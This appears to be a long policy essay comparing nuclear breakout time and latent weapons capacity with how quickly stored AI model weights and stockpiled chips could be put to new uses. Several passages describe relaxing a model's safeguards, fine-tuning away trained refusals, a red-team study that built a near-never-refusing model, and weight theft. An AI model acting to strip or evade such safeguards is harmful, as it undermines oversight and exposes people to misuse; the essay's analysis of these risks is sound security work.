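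Lewis (2026), in *The 700 Club*, writes that the United States, Russia and China all have fewer than 700 deployed launchers, and suggests that each promise to stay below that number. Satellites could check this by counting missiles and bombers, without inspectors on the ground. They would not show how many warheads each missile carries, so all three states could load stored warheads onto their missiles without breaking the promise. Lewis regards the promise as a way to gain time for talks.

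Monitoring was already weak before the treaty ended. Russia stopped cooperating with inspections in 2023. NTI, an American nuclear security organisation, notes that the State Department never detected a Russian breakout, but for three years could not confirm that Russia was obeying the warhead limit. The department thought Russia might have exceeded the limit by a small number during parts of 2024, but was highly confident that there had been no large-scale violation. That was enough to meet the American standard for verification, which tolerates late detection of small violations.

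A few hundred extra warheads matter little when each side already deploys more than 1,700, many of them on submarines that the other cannot reliably find. Either country could also respond by loading its own stored warheads at roughly the same speed. The quickest part of the reserve to use is on bombers, which a 2010 American review judged to pose no first-strike threat.

Knox explains that adding warheads to land-based missiles would be more dangerous because the missiles stand in fixed silos. An attacker that needs two warheads to destroy a silo would use more warheads than it destroyed if the missile inside carried one, but fewer if it carried three. The United States removed all but one warhead from each of its land-based missiles partly to make them less attractive targets. Putting the warheads back would take years, but it would give Russia more reason to strike first in a crisis and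 the United States more reason to launch early.

So far the rivalry has been fairly calm with this reserve in place. But there is less than a year of evidence from the period without a treaty, and the Federation of American Scientists expects both governments to plan increasingly for the worst case as they learn less about each other's forces.

### Iran's breakout time

Officials and analysts usually use "breakout time" more narrowly for Iran, to mean the time needed to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. The published figures therefore mark the point when warning becomes difficult, well before Iran would have a usable weapon or any military advantage.

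In 2015 American officials estimated Iran's breakout time, the time it would need to produce enough fissile material for one bomb, at two to three months. That year Iran and six world powers agreed to the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, which limited Iran's uranium and equipment and gave international inspectors wide access. The officials expected the agreement to lengthen breakout time to at least a year. The United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019. In February 2023 Colin Kahl, a senior Pentagon official, told Congress that Iran would need about 12 days.

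The timing test shows why the change worried other governments. Suppose inspectors would notice a violation within a month, and governments would then need four months to agree on a response and carry it out. A breakout time of a year would leave at least seven months to spare. With a breakout time of 12 days, Iran could have the material before inspectors reported the violation. A government that cannot count on stopping a breakout after it starts has more reason to act beforehand.

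On 13 June 2025 Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites, military commanders and scientists. The United States bombed three nuclear sites nine days later. Israel's government said Iran was moving towards a weapon. American intelligence agencies had told Congress in March that they did not believe Iran was building one.

A short breakout time cannot fully explain the attack, because Iran had by then spent several years within weeks of having enough material for a bomb. More recently, attacking Iran had come to look less dangerous. During 2024 Israel had severely weakened Hezbollah, the Lebanese group that Iran armed partly to deter such an attack, and had damaged Iran's air defences.

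The strikes had two opposing effects on the timing test. They damaged equipment that Iran would need for a breakout, which should lengthen breakout time. But they also interrupted inspections, and for months afterwards inspectors could not establish where Iran's most highly enriched uranium was. Rivals may get less warning from a smaller programme that nobody can observe than from a larger one under inspection.

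The attacks may also have made later responses slower. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* notes that Russia helped negotiate the 2015 agreement and that China supported earlier sanctions. Both now resist pressuring Iran. Some observers think the American withdrawal and the 2025 strikes damaged their trust in the United States, although the institute dates the collapse of Russian cooperation mainly to the invasion of Ukraine. Without those two countries, new sanctions would do less harm to Iran's economy.

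Other states in the region are considering reserves too. The Saudi crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman, said of Iran in 2023, "If they get one, we have to have one." Stallard (2026) reports in *The new nuclear terror* that the United States signed a nuclear energy agreement with Saudi Arabia in July 2026. Nuclear proliferation experts feared that the agreement could let the kingdom enrich uranium and so shorten its path to a bomb. Within a day Trump insisted that it would allow no enrichment.

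### Soviet biological weapons

The Soviet Union held a reserve capacity to make biological weapons, and its rivals knew very little about it. It joined the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which bans states from developing, making or stockpiling such weapons, and then secretly expanded its own programme. The programme included factories that would start making weapons if the government expected a major war. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme in 1992. Ken Alibek, a senior manager who moved to the United States that year, later described the mobilisation plans. The convention has no inspectors and does not limit the size of civilian plants, so a standby factory could pass for ordinary industry.

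The United States gave up its biological weapons in 1969 and did not rebuild them, but its restraint is poor evidence that standby factories are stabilising. American officials suspected a Soviet violation, especially after anthrax killed dozens of people near a military site in Sverdlovsk in 1979, but they learned the scale of the programme only when a senior scientist defected in 1989. A reserve can neither frighten rivals into attacking nor deter them if they do not know about it. The United States could also threaten to answer a biological attack with nuclear weapons.

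Much about the case remains uncertain, including how much the factories could have produced and when Soviet leaders would have used the weapons. Russia has kept its military biological sites closed to foreign inspectors.

### Does nuclear latency deter?

Four cases are too few to show what a reserve usually does. Nuclear latency provides more cases, since by one estimate that Ford cites, about 40 countries could have built nuclear weapons by 1997. *Almost Nuclear* (2015), by Matthew Fuhrmann and Benjamin Tkach, records which countries had plants for enriching uranium or separating plutonium between 1939 and 2012. It found that 31 countries had developed the capacity to build nuclear weapons and that only 10 of those had gone on to build them. It also found that latent states were less likely to be targets in militarised disputes, meaning those in which a government threatens, displays or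 uses force.

Latency can also attract attacks. *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), by Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps, covers every case from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear programme or seriously considered it. Attack was more likely if the two countries had fought before, if their foreign policies diverged and if the country with the programme was highly autocratic. Latency could make most states slightly safer and still put a few, such as Iran, in much greater danger.

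Both studies have to account for *selection*, because states do not acquire latency at random. A government with dangerous neighbours has more reason to seek latency and is also more likely to end up in disputes whatever it does. Suppose 100 of 200 states are latent, and latency halves the risk of a dispute for any state that has it.

| | Latent states | In a dispute | Other states | In a dispute |
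|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous regions | 80 | 16 (20%) | 20 | 8 (40%) |
| Safe regions | 20 | 1 (5%) | 80 | 8 (10%) |
| All regions | 100 | 17 (17%) | 100 | 16 (16%) |

In each kind of region, latent states have half the risk of other states. But their overall risk, in the bottom row, is slightly higher because most of them are in dangerous regions. A researcher who compared only the totals would conclude that latency does not deter.

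Selection can also exaggerate the effect of latency if states such as Germany and Japan are counted as successes. Both acquired their nuclear industries largely to generate electricity, and both are rich, have powerful allies and would rarely face attack even without latency. Researchers can compare states with similar neighbours, wealth and alliances, but they cannot measure everything that makes a government feel threatened.

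States also stop being latent when they build weapons, as India and Pakistan did after years of latency. In 1993 James Woolsey, the director of the CIA, said that both could assemble nuclear weapons within a very short time, and that it made very little difference whether the weapons were already assembled or a few days away. The two countries had agreed in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear facilities, and neither attacked. Latency had not led to war between them, but they kept competing, and in 1998 both tested weapons openly.

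In August 2026 Fuhrmann revisited his argument in *Does Latent Nuclear Deterrence Really Work?* and named three conditions that give latent deterrence the best chance of success. The state must be able to make the material for a bomb, it must persuade others that it is not already determined to build one, and the stakes must be high enough for its threat to be credible. He thinks Germany, the Netherlands and Japan meet these conditions particularly well. Iran before the strikes could probably have met the first and third, but it had failed to convince Israel that it was not already determined to build a bomb.

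The first two conditions are in tension, because each step that shortens the path to a bomb makes the threat more credible but also makes it harder to believe that the state will stop. Political changes at home can weaken the reassurance even if the state acquires no new equipment. In polls that Stallard cites, 76 per cent of South Koreans wanted their country to have its own nuclear weapons, compared with 34 per cent of the country's security experts. Half of the experts who were opposed said they would change their minds if the United States reduced its military presence.

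Japan's experience also suggests that latency may work better on friends than on enemies. After North Korea's first nuclear test in 2006, US Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice hurried to Tokyo to confirm that the United States would defend Japan. The Japanese foreign minister then said that Japan was "absolutely not considering" nuclear weapons. Ford reads this as Japan benefiting from weapons it had not built. But the benefit was a promise from an ally, so the episode is weak evidence that Japanese latency would deter China.

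### Why some reserves led to attack

How quickly states could ready their weapons does not explain why some cases stayed calm and others turned violent. American and Russian crews could arm their bombers within days or weeks, and India and Pakistan could assemble weapons about as quickly. Iran would have needed longer to finish a usable weapon, yet Israel and the United States attacked it.

A better guide is what each government expected to lose by waiting. An American submarine at sea can retaliate next month as well as today, so the United States has time to find out what Russia is doing with its stored warheads. German generals in 1914 thought that every day of Russian preparation reduced Germany's chance of victory. Israel's government considered a nuclear-armed Iran too dangerous to accept, even though Israel is widely believed to have nuclear weapons and might have relied on them to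 deter Iran, as the United States and Russia deter each other.

How a reserve is changing matters as well as its size. American and Russian reserves changed slowly while New START was in force, so neither side faced a date after which it would be too late to respond. In 1914, by contrast, Germany expected Russian rearmament to peak in 1917 and could argue that an attack would be harder later. Israel could argue the same in 2025, because published estimates of Iran's breakout time had fallen from a year to less than two weeks.

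An attacker also has to think it is likely to succeed without suffering unacceptable harm. The United States keeps hundreds of its bombers' warheads in one underground complex in Albuquerque, New Mexico, which is a fixed and well-known target. But Russia could not gain from destroying it, because the weapons already on American submarines would survive, and the United States could retaliate with them. Iran's plants were also fixed and well known, but Iran had no comparable force with which to retaliate.

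These conditions tend to occur together, so the historical cases cannot show how much each one matters. States that fear each other are more likely to make their reserves quicker to use, to keep inspectors out and to prepare attacks on each other's facilities. A reserve that appears to have caused a war may partly be a sign that the war was already likely.

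## How quickly can stored model weights be put to a new use?

The owner of a stored AI model can have it running within minutes or hours if the servers are free, whereas American and Russian crews would need weeks to put stored warheads back on their bombers. If the model can already do what the owner wants, the owner only has to load the file and decide who may use it. Otherwise the owner has to train the model further or build a better one, so fast loading helps less.

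| Step | What it changes | Rough time and cost |
|---|---|---|
| Copy and load the file | where the model runs | minutes to hours, almost free |
| Change the safeguards around it | what it will do, and for whom | little more than the time to decide |
| Fine-tune it | its behaviour and some narrow skills | days to weeks, up to a few million dollars |
| Train it for longer | a wider range of skills | weeks to months |
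| Train a successor | general ability | months, at the highest cost |

Developers seldom publish how long a training run took, so the last three rows are estimates from budgets and release dates.

The first row is simple arithmetic. GLM-5.3 Flash, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai lets anyone download, has 320 billion weights, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. At one byte each, they fill 320 gigabytes. A data-centre connection of 10 gigabits per second carries 1.25 gigabytes a second, so it would copy the file in a little over four minutes. A home connection of 100 megabits per second would take about seven hours. The servers then load the same 320 gigabytes into their chips' memory.

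### One model with different safeguards

Developers add *safeguards* to a commercial model to limit what customers can get from it. Some are separate programs that block dangerous requests and answers, and a developer can change these without changing the weights. Others come from training the model to refuse.

On 1 September 2026 the American company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes them as two configurations of one model, with "identical model weights". Fable is for general use and blocks some work in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos relaxes some of those blocks for people and organisations that Anthropic has vetted. An earlier pair, released in June, worked similarly. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) explains that Fable 5 passed risky requests to a weaker model. Nachez's *Same model,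 different safeguards* reports that Anthropic describes these safeguards as a layer of settings, separate from the weights, that it applies when the model runs.

OpenAI also restricts part of what its model GPT-6 Astra can do. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) rates Astra as the company's first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. In one evaluation, it found and used two flaws unknown to the software's makers. OpenAI planned to release Astra widely but to limit advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers at first. In November, OpenAI offered a model called GPT-6 Cyber to selected customers, according to Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* ("Almost free Chinese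 AI models rival the top American ones").

Some AI models are an unusual kind of reserve, because the public uses them every day while their developers hold back part of what they can do. A company that changed its policy, or a government that took control of the company, could use the withheld capabilities without any new training, and would probably take longer to decide to do so than to carry out the decision.

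Careful release takes longer, though an owner in a hurry could skip the precautions. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened its protections. Z.ai spent two weeks testing GLM-5.3 with security partners before it published the weights.

Trained refusals are harder to switch off because they are part of the weights. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests that tried to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59 per cent for an earlier model. To remove those refusals, an owner would normally have to fine-tune the model.

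### What fine-tuning adds

In August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss-120b model. Before the release, its researchers studied how dangerous a skilled and well-funded group could make the model (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). They assumed that the group could not have trained such a model from scratch but could spend a seven-figure dollar sum on computing time. If a chip costs $2 an hour, $2 million buys a million chip-hours. If the work could be divided perfectly, that would take 2,000 chips about three weeks or 10,000 chips about four days.

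The researchers first produced a version that almost never refused a request and kept its other abilities. They also tried to make the model as capable as possible in biology, where they gave it specialist problems and a web browser, and in cybersecurity, where they gave it 264 puzzles from hacking competitions. They mainly used *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts many tasks and the training favours whatever led to success.

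They compared the results with those of three open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking), and with those of o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below its "High" danger level in both fields.

The model's biology scores rose substantially, partly because it had stopped refusing to answer. It beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's tests and did worse than o3 on the others. It fell short of human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. On tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit, it did about as well as o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's model with a browser.

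In cybersecurity, the extra training made little difference. The improvement on professional-level puzzles was within the margin of error. On simulated computer networks, every model, including o3, scored zero unless it received hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly, misusing tools and giving up too soon, which training on more hacking puzzles did little to fix. Other methods added no more than four percentage points.

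Wallace and colleagues also estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75 per cent of the professional puzzles. An attacker with a copy of a program could make that many attempts in its own laboratory, but would risk discovery by making them on a live network.

OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that even the fine-tuned versions did not reach the High level, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). OpenAI wanted to release the model, so it had an interest in that conclusion. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that larger training sets and better tools might have produced more capable versions. They also did not fine-tune the competing open models, so the comparison understates what an attacker could do with those models.

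The reassuring result applies to a model from mid-2025. The explanation for it, that fine-tuning mostly directs abilities a model already has, probably still holds. A few weeks of fine-tuning would therefore achieve more with a stronger model. In 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, on a simulated attack against a company network. The attack had 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that, without any special preparation, the model kept pace with a leading closed model until about step 11, then stalled. The comparison with OpenAI's result is rough because the test networks differ, but a fine-tuner in 2026 would clearly start from a better position.

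### When the stored model is not good enough

If fine-tuning falls short, the owner can train the model for much longer with reinforcement learning on a wider range of tasks, or train a successor. Release dates give a rough idea of how long this takes. The training data for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 run up to June 2026, and Anthropic released the models on 1 September, so all the training and testing after the last of the data took three months at most. The previous pair came out twelve weeks earlier, on 9 June. But developers can work on several models at once, so a successor may take much longer to build than the gap between releases.

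The difference between these steps matters for the timing test. Suppose a rival needs one month to notice a breakout and another to respond, and the owner needs two weeks to carry out an operation once the model is ready. If the owner must first spend three months on training, the rival can finish responding six weeks before the operation is complete. If the owner only has to change the safeguards, the operation is complete six weeks before the rival can finish responding. To estimate how much warning it will get, a government therefore needs to know what the other side's existing models can do, as well as how quickly the other side can train new ones.

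### How weights differ from warheads

An additional copy of a model needs only storage space, whereas each additional warhead needs its own plutonium. Running many copies at once does take many chips. To destroy a reserve of weights, an enemy would have to find every copy. The owner can keep a copy on a disk in a safe, and so has less need for the deep tunnels that Drell and Jeanloz proposed for weapons factories. The data centres that run the model are much easier to find and attack.

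Because weights are easy to copy, they are also easier to steal without the owner noticing. A thief can copy the file and leave the original in place, whereas a stolen warhead would be missing from the inventory. The owner of the weights might learn of the theft from network records or an informant, or might never find out.

A thief who took Fable 5.1's weights would also have Mythos 5.1's, because the two models have the same weights. The programs that block dangerous requests would stay on Anthropic's servers. Any refusals Anthropic trained into the model would come with the weights, but AISI says that people with access to the weights can often reverse such training easily.

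Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, want states to keep the weights of the most advanced models away from terrorists and other "rogue actors". They count insider threats and the trade-off between security and productivity among the harder problems. Tighter controls on a model's weights slow the work of the staff who improve it.

A successful theft could distort both sides' planning. The leader might estimate the follower's breakout time from its chips, researchers and published models, and conclude that the follower needs a year to catch up. But if the follower had secretly copied the leader's best model, it would need only enough chips to run the model and time to adapt it. The leader would be like a disarmed state whose rival had hidden some plutonium. A cautious government that only suspected a theft could also assume that it has less time than the visible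 evidence suggests.

Stolen weights contain the model only as it was on the day of the theft. Unless the thief can steal again or continue the training, its copy will fall behind the owner's newer models.

### How long a lead lasts

A well-maintained warhead can destroy the same city after ten years in storage. A stored model also keeps its original capabilities, but its value relative to what rivals have falls as other models improve and defenders repair the weaknesses it could have exploited.

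Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines the results of many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best models' scores have lately risen by about 15 points a year. Suppose A stores a model that scores 5 points higher than B's best, and B's models improve at that pace. B catches up in four months, and four months later its best model is 5 points ahead of the stored one. A can stay ahead by training new models, but the stored one will still lose its lead. If A needs a month to fine-tune the stored model and another to prepare an operation, B will have closed half the gap before the operation begins.

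Open-weight models also limit how long a lead lasts. Once an equally good model is free to download, a rival can use it without training or stealing one. There are several recent estimates of how far the best open models trail the best closed ones.

| Source | What was compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | general capability since January 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 on short cybersecurity tasks | 4 months |
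| AISI | GLM-5.2 on long simulated attacks | just under 7 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 on a cybersecurity index | 6 to 7 months |

The conversion from points to months is also rough. Epoch AI gives the average lag as 4 months or 8 points, but at 15 points a year, 8 points would take more than six months. Models improve in jumps, and the leading closed models may have improved unusually fast in early 2026.

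In cybersecurity, AISI found that open models released from January to September 2025 lagged by 6 to 10 months. Its 2026 figures suggest that the gap has narrowed. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives the newest estimate, which is at the upper end of AISI's 2026 range. Barry used a different index and a newer model, so the two figures do not show that the gap has widened again.

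A model that is a few months behind can still be much less capable. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable in cybersecurity than the strongest closed American models. The company Vals later found a smaller difference on two simulated networks. Mediafax reports that a restricted OpenAI model achieved about 81 per cent of the goals, compared with 73 per cent for an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In the harder scenario, where the attacker had to move between two organisations' networks, OpenAI's model achieved 27 of 31 goals and DeepSeek's achieved 21. An attempt cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek's model and $17 to $46 with OpenAI's.

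### What a lead is worth to an army

A general index is a poor guide to military value because it combines many subjects, and a 5-point lead might come mostly from work that has no military use. Epoch AI built a separate cybersecurity index from about fifteen tests, which it says mostly measure how well a model can write *exploits*, programs that take advantage of a flaw.

Even a specialised score can mislead, because many military tasks have thresholds. If an attack has 32 steps and only the last one gives control of the target, a model that stalls at step 11 and one that stalls at step 25 may be equally useless. A small improvement that takes the second model to step 32 could matter more than all the earlier ones. Tests are also easier than attacks on an alert opponent. AISI's simulated networks, for example, have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm.

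The armed forces also have to be able to use the model. For *AI and International Security*, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) interviewed American national security experts, who often said adoption would be decisive. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the navy, told them that the effect on the military is "not predominantly dependent on the technology, but on the assimilation process". He compared the problem to a feast in front of someone whose jaw is wired shut. An army that needs two years to change its procedures and train its staff would gain little from a four-month lead.

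A discovery made during the lead could outlast it. Pruet and colleagues imagine AI speeding up research on undersea sensing tenfold, which could threaten the submarines that many nuclear forces rely on. A government that used a four-month lead to find a new way of tracking submarines would still have the method when its model was no longer the best. Its rival would have to make the same discovery or change its submarines. The lead would matter most to a state that could quickly turn it into a lasting advantage.

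### Pressure to use a capability before it expires

Hendrycks and colleagues warn that one state's pursuit of a decisive AI breakthrough could tempt its rivals "to act before their window closes". The leader may also have a reason to act soon if its stored model will lose most of its value in a few months.

Governments have faced this problem with *zero-days*, software flaws that the maker does not know about. Intelligence agencies keep some secret to use against an opponent later. A zero-day becomes much less useful once someone else reports it and the maker issues a fix.

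In *Timing of Cyber Conflict* (2014), Robert Axelrod and Rumen Iliev modelled the choice between using a cyber capability now and saving it for later. The choice depends partly on *persistence*, the chance that a capability left unused now will still work later, and *stealth*, the chance that it will still work after being used. Low persistence favours early use because the capability may stop working before it is used. High stealth also favours early use because the capability will probably still work afterwards.

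A simplified version shows how much shelf life can matter. Suppose a government has a capability that works only once. Using it in an ordinary month is worth 1, and using it in a serious crisis is worth 10. Each month has a 2 per cent chance of bringing such a crisis. Let *p* be the chance that an unused capability survives to the next month, and let *V* be its value at the start of a month to a government that saves it for a crisis. Then

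*V* = 0.02 × 10 + 0.98*pV*, so *V* = 0.2 / (1 − 0.98*p*).

In an ordinary month, the government can take 1 now or wait, which is worth *pV*.

| Average life of the capability | *p* | Value of waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.9 years | 0.988 | 6.2 | wait |
| 1 year | 0.917 | 1.8 | wait |
| 4 months | 0.75 | 0.6 | use it now |

The first row uses the average life of 6.9 years that Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart found in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), a RAND study of more than 200 zero-days. A government with flaws that last this long could wait to use them. In this example, waiting stops being the better choice when the average life falls below about six and a half months. The stakes are invented, and higher stakes in a crisis would lower that threshold, but a shorter life always makes waiting less attractive.

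AI is probably now shortening the time that software flaws stay secret. In early 2026 an Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, found 22 flaws in the Firefox browser in two weeks. Firefox's maker, Mozilla, rated 14 of them highly severe, almost a fifth as many highly severe flaws as it had fixed in all of 2025, according to Anthropic. Mozilla then tried an early version of a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reports that a single release, Firefox 150, fixed 271 flaws found in that trial. Any government that had been saving some of the same flaws could no longer use them against people who installed the update.

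The effect extends beyond one browser. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes a spike in disclosed flaws after Mythos Preview. A study that Mediafax cites found that 13 large American firms with early access to the model disclosed about 120 per cent more flaws than a comparison with Chinese firms would have predicted, but only about 40 per cent more than a comparison with large non-Chinese firms would have. Lambert's *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026) describes a wave of critical disclosures in October that people called "Black October".

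These counts suggest that persistence is falling, which in Axelrod and Iliev's model is a reason to use old flaws sooner. They cannot show whether a government used a secret flaw early because it expected to lose it.

But AI also makes new exploits cheaper. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a test in which GLM-5.3 studied Firefox fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users. The model turned them into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. A government that can produce a new exploit when it needs one has less reason to use an old one before it expires. Like a latent nuclear state, it would rely on its capacity to make weapons instead of on a stockpile.

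Unlike a zero-day, a model is not used up when someone runs it. A company can sell access to the same model every day, and a state can use it for research or to repair its own software. AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare, and the restricted release of Mythos and Astra lets some defenders start early. A company or state whose lead will expire can therefore get much of the lead's value without attacking anyone.

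The pressure to attack also depends on what the owner expects to have next. A developer that expects a better model in three months loses little by leaving its current one unused. But a state that expects its rival to overtake it, as Germany expected of Russia in 1914, may see its current model as its last chance. Even then, attacking early makes sense only if the state could win something lasting before it loses its lead.

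## How quickly can stockpiled compute be redirected?

The owner of a stored model needs chips to run it at scale or to train a successor, and most working chips are already in use. How soon the owner can redirect chips depends on whether they are in a warehouse or at an unfinished site, in a data centre that serves customers, or in a cluster where researchers train and test new models.

Analysts usually count compute in *H100 equivalents*, named after a chip that Nvidia began selling in 2022. A chip that can do twice as many operations a second as an H100 counts as two. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* calls this an imperfect proxy because real performance can differ from the specifications. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chip companies had sold about 20 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2025, and that 12 to 16 million of them were running.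 The total sold had tripled during the year. Epoch AI expected similar growth in 2026, which would bring the total to about 60 million.

| Where the chips are | What has to happen first | Rough time |
|---|---|---|
| In storage, with a powered site ready | install, connect and test them | weeks to 3 months |
| In storage, without a site | find a building and power too | 4 months at best, often over a year |
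| Serving customers, to run another model | move or drop the customers, load the model | hours to days |
| Serving customers, to train a model | also set up training software and perhaps faster connections | days to months |
| Doing research | stop the experiments | hours to days |

The first row comes from a company's own installation times. The others are rough estimates.

### Chips in storage

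CoreWeave, an American company that rents out chips, said in May 2025 that it needed about three months to turn delivered hardware into a working service. By late 2025 it needed only weeks. CoreWeave installs chips all the time, in buildings that already have power and cooling.

Without such a building, the wait is longer. Elon Musk's company xAI says it took 122 days to turn a disused factory in Memphis into Colossus 1, a data centre that opened with 100,000 Nvidia chips. Most new sites take longer, often because they need a new connection to the electricity grid. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and a data centre draws about twice as much power as the chips inside it. Running a million stockpiled H100s would therefore take about 1.4 gigawatts, enough for roughly 1.1 million American homes.

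The 4 to 8 million H100 equivalents that were sold but not running at the end of 2025 were probably not a deliberate reserve. Epoch AI got that range by assuming a delay of three to six months between sale and use, so most of these chips would have been on their way to a customer. A company that left them in storage would lose income while newer chips made them obsolete. A government preparing a breakout might accept that loss, and it could also cut the remaining delay to weeks by building and powering an empty site in advance.

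### Chips that serve customers

Chips that serve customers already have power and cooling. If the owner only wants to use them to run many copies of an existing model, for hacking or research, the main delay is deciding which customers to cut off.

Training a new model on these chips is harder. In a large training run, thousands of chips work on the same model and have to combine their results after every small step, so they need very fast connections. Chips that answer customers' questions may work in groups of only a few dozen, with little communication needed between groups. An operator can switch a site built for both purposes within days, but rewiring a site that can only serve customers might take months.

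Reinforcement learning reduces this difference. Much of its computing goes into generating attempts at tasks, which is the same kind of work as answering customers' queries. Chips with slow connections can generate the attempts and send them to a better-connected cluster that updates the weights.

The developer also needs the right to use the chips. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic rented nearly all of the compute they used. To get more at short notice, a developer has to persuade an owner to take chips from another customer, perhaps in breach of a contract. If the parties agree, a whole data centre can change users without anyone moving a chip. In 2026 xAI agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, by then about 300,000 H100 equivalents, to its competitor Anthropic.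 Anthropic will pay up to $15 billion a year for it and part of a second site. An American president could also use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government put its own orders ahead of a company's other customers.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the total compute five leading developers had for research and customers at the end of 2025.

| Developer | H100 equivalents | 90 per cent range |
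|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 million | 1.3–2.2 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.6 million | 1.0–2.5 million |
| Anthropic | 1.2 million | 0.8–1.7 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.0 million | 0.6–1.6 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.6 million | 0.55–0.7 million |

Together they had about 6.1 million, probably a little under half of what was running worldwide. Much of the rest ran smaller developers' models or the systems that choose which posts and advertisements people see.

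OpenAI divided its compute roughly equally between research and customers in 2025. If it had dropped all its customers, it could have doubled the compute for research, but it would have lost most of its income. Gan assumes that the pace of research rises with the square root of compute. On that assumption, doubling the compute would have made research about 41 per cent faster.

### Chips that do research

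Research chips are the quickest to redirect to training, because they already have the necessary connections and software. Most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than the final training of models it released, and Epoch AI sees the same pattern at other developers. A developer could cancel its experiments and move their chips to one large training run within days, but it would lose what it might have learned from them about the next model. Outsiders would notice little, since the same chips would be drawing similar power in the same buildings.

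In a short race, the chips that are ready first matter most. Suppose a training run would take 100 days on a developer's research chips. The developer has the same number of chips serving customers, which can join the run after 20 days, and the same number in storage, which take 90 days to prepare. The research chips do a fifth of the work in the first 20 days. With twice as many chips, the remaining 80 days of work take 40, so the run ends on day 60, a month before the stored chips are ready. Real runs do not speed up in exact proportion to the number of chips, so the saving would be smaller. But a rival that counted only the research chips would expect the run to take 100 days, when it might take little more than 60.

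### China's chips

Estimates of China's share of AI compute vary because they count different things. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, about 72 per cent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts the share that Chinese companies own at just over 5 per cent, excluding smuggled chips. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the newsletter ChinaTalk, also counts chips abroad that Chinese companies can use over the internet. It estimates the total at 2.8 million H100 equivalents, about a seventh of the 20 million sold.

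| Source of China's compute | H100 equivalents | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Remote access to chips abroad | 1.0 million | 600,000–1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

The chips abroad would be the least dependable in a breakout because their owners could cut off access. Excluding them leaves about 1.8 million chips in China, compared with roughly 14 million in the United States.

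China's chips are also harder to switch from serving customers to training. Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with American export rules. It has about 15 per cent of the arithmetic power of Nvidia's H200 but fast memory, which suits it better to running models than to training them. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese-made chips as unstable and poorly documented, and expects Chinese developers to keep training on Western chips when they can get them. Those developers could still train on Chinese-made chips at extra cost.

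ChinaTalk thinks training the leading Chinese models takes the country's best chips, such as Nvidia's H800s and newer smuggled chips. By its figures, all the H800s and smuggled chips total about 570,000 H100 equivalents, a third of what OpenAI alone had.

Estimates of how much of China's compute stock is idle are mostly guesswork. ChinaTalk checked its total of 2.8 million H100 equivalents by adding up the work that Chinese AI systems do, which would need about 560,000. It then assumed that only 20 per cent of the country's chips are working at any moment, with the rest in transit, between training runs or in reserve, and so arrived at 2.8 million again. Assuming 10 per cent would have given 5.6 million, and 30 per cent would have given 1.9 million. The match between the two totals is therefore weak evidence for either of them, or for a large idle reserve.

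### Buying ahead of export controls

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. After each of the first two rounds of controls, Nvidia designed weaker chips that it could still sell there, and the next round covered those too.

| Chip | Legal to sell to China until | Number bought | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | October 2022 | 198,000 | 62,000 |
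| A800 and H800 | October 2023 | 237,000 | 155,000 |
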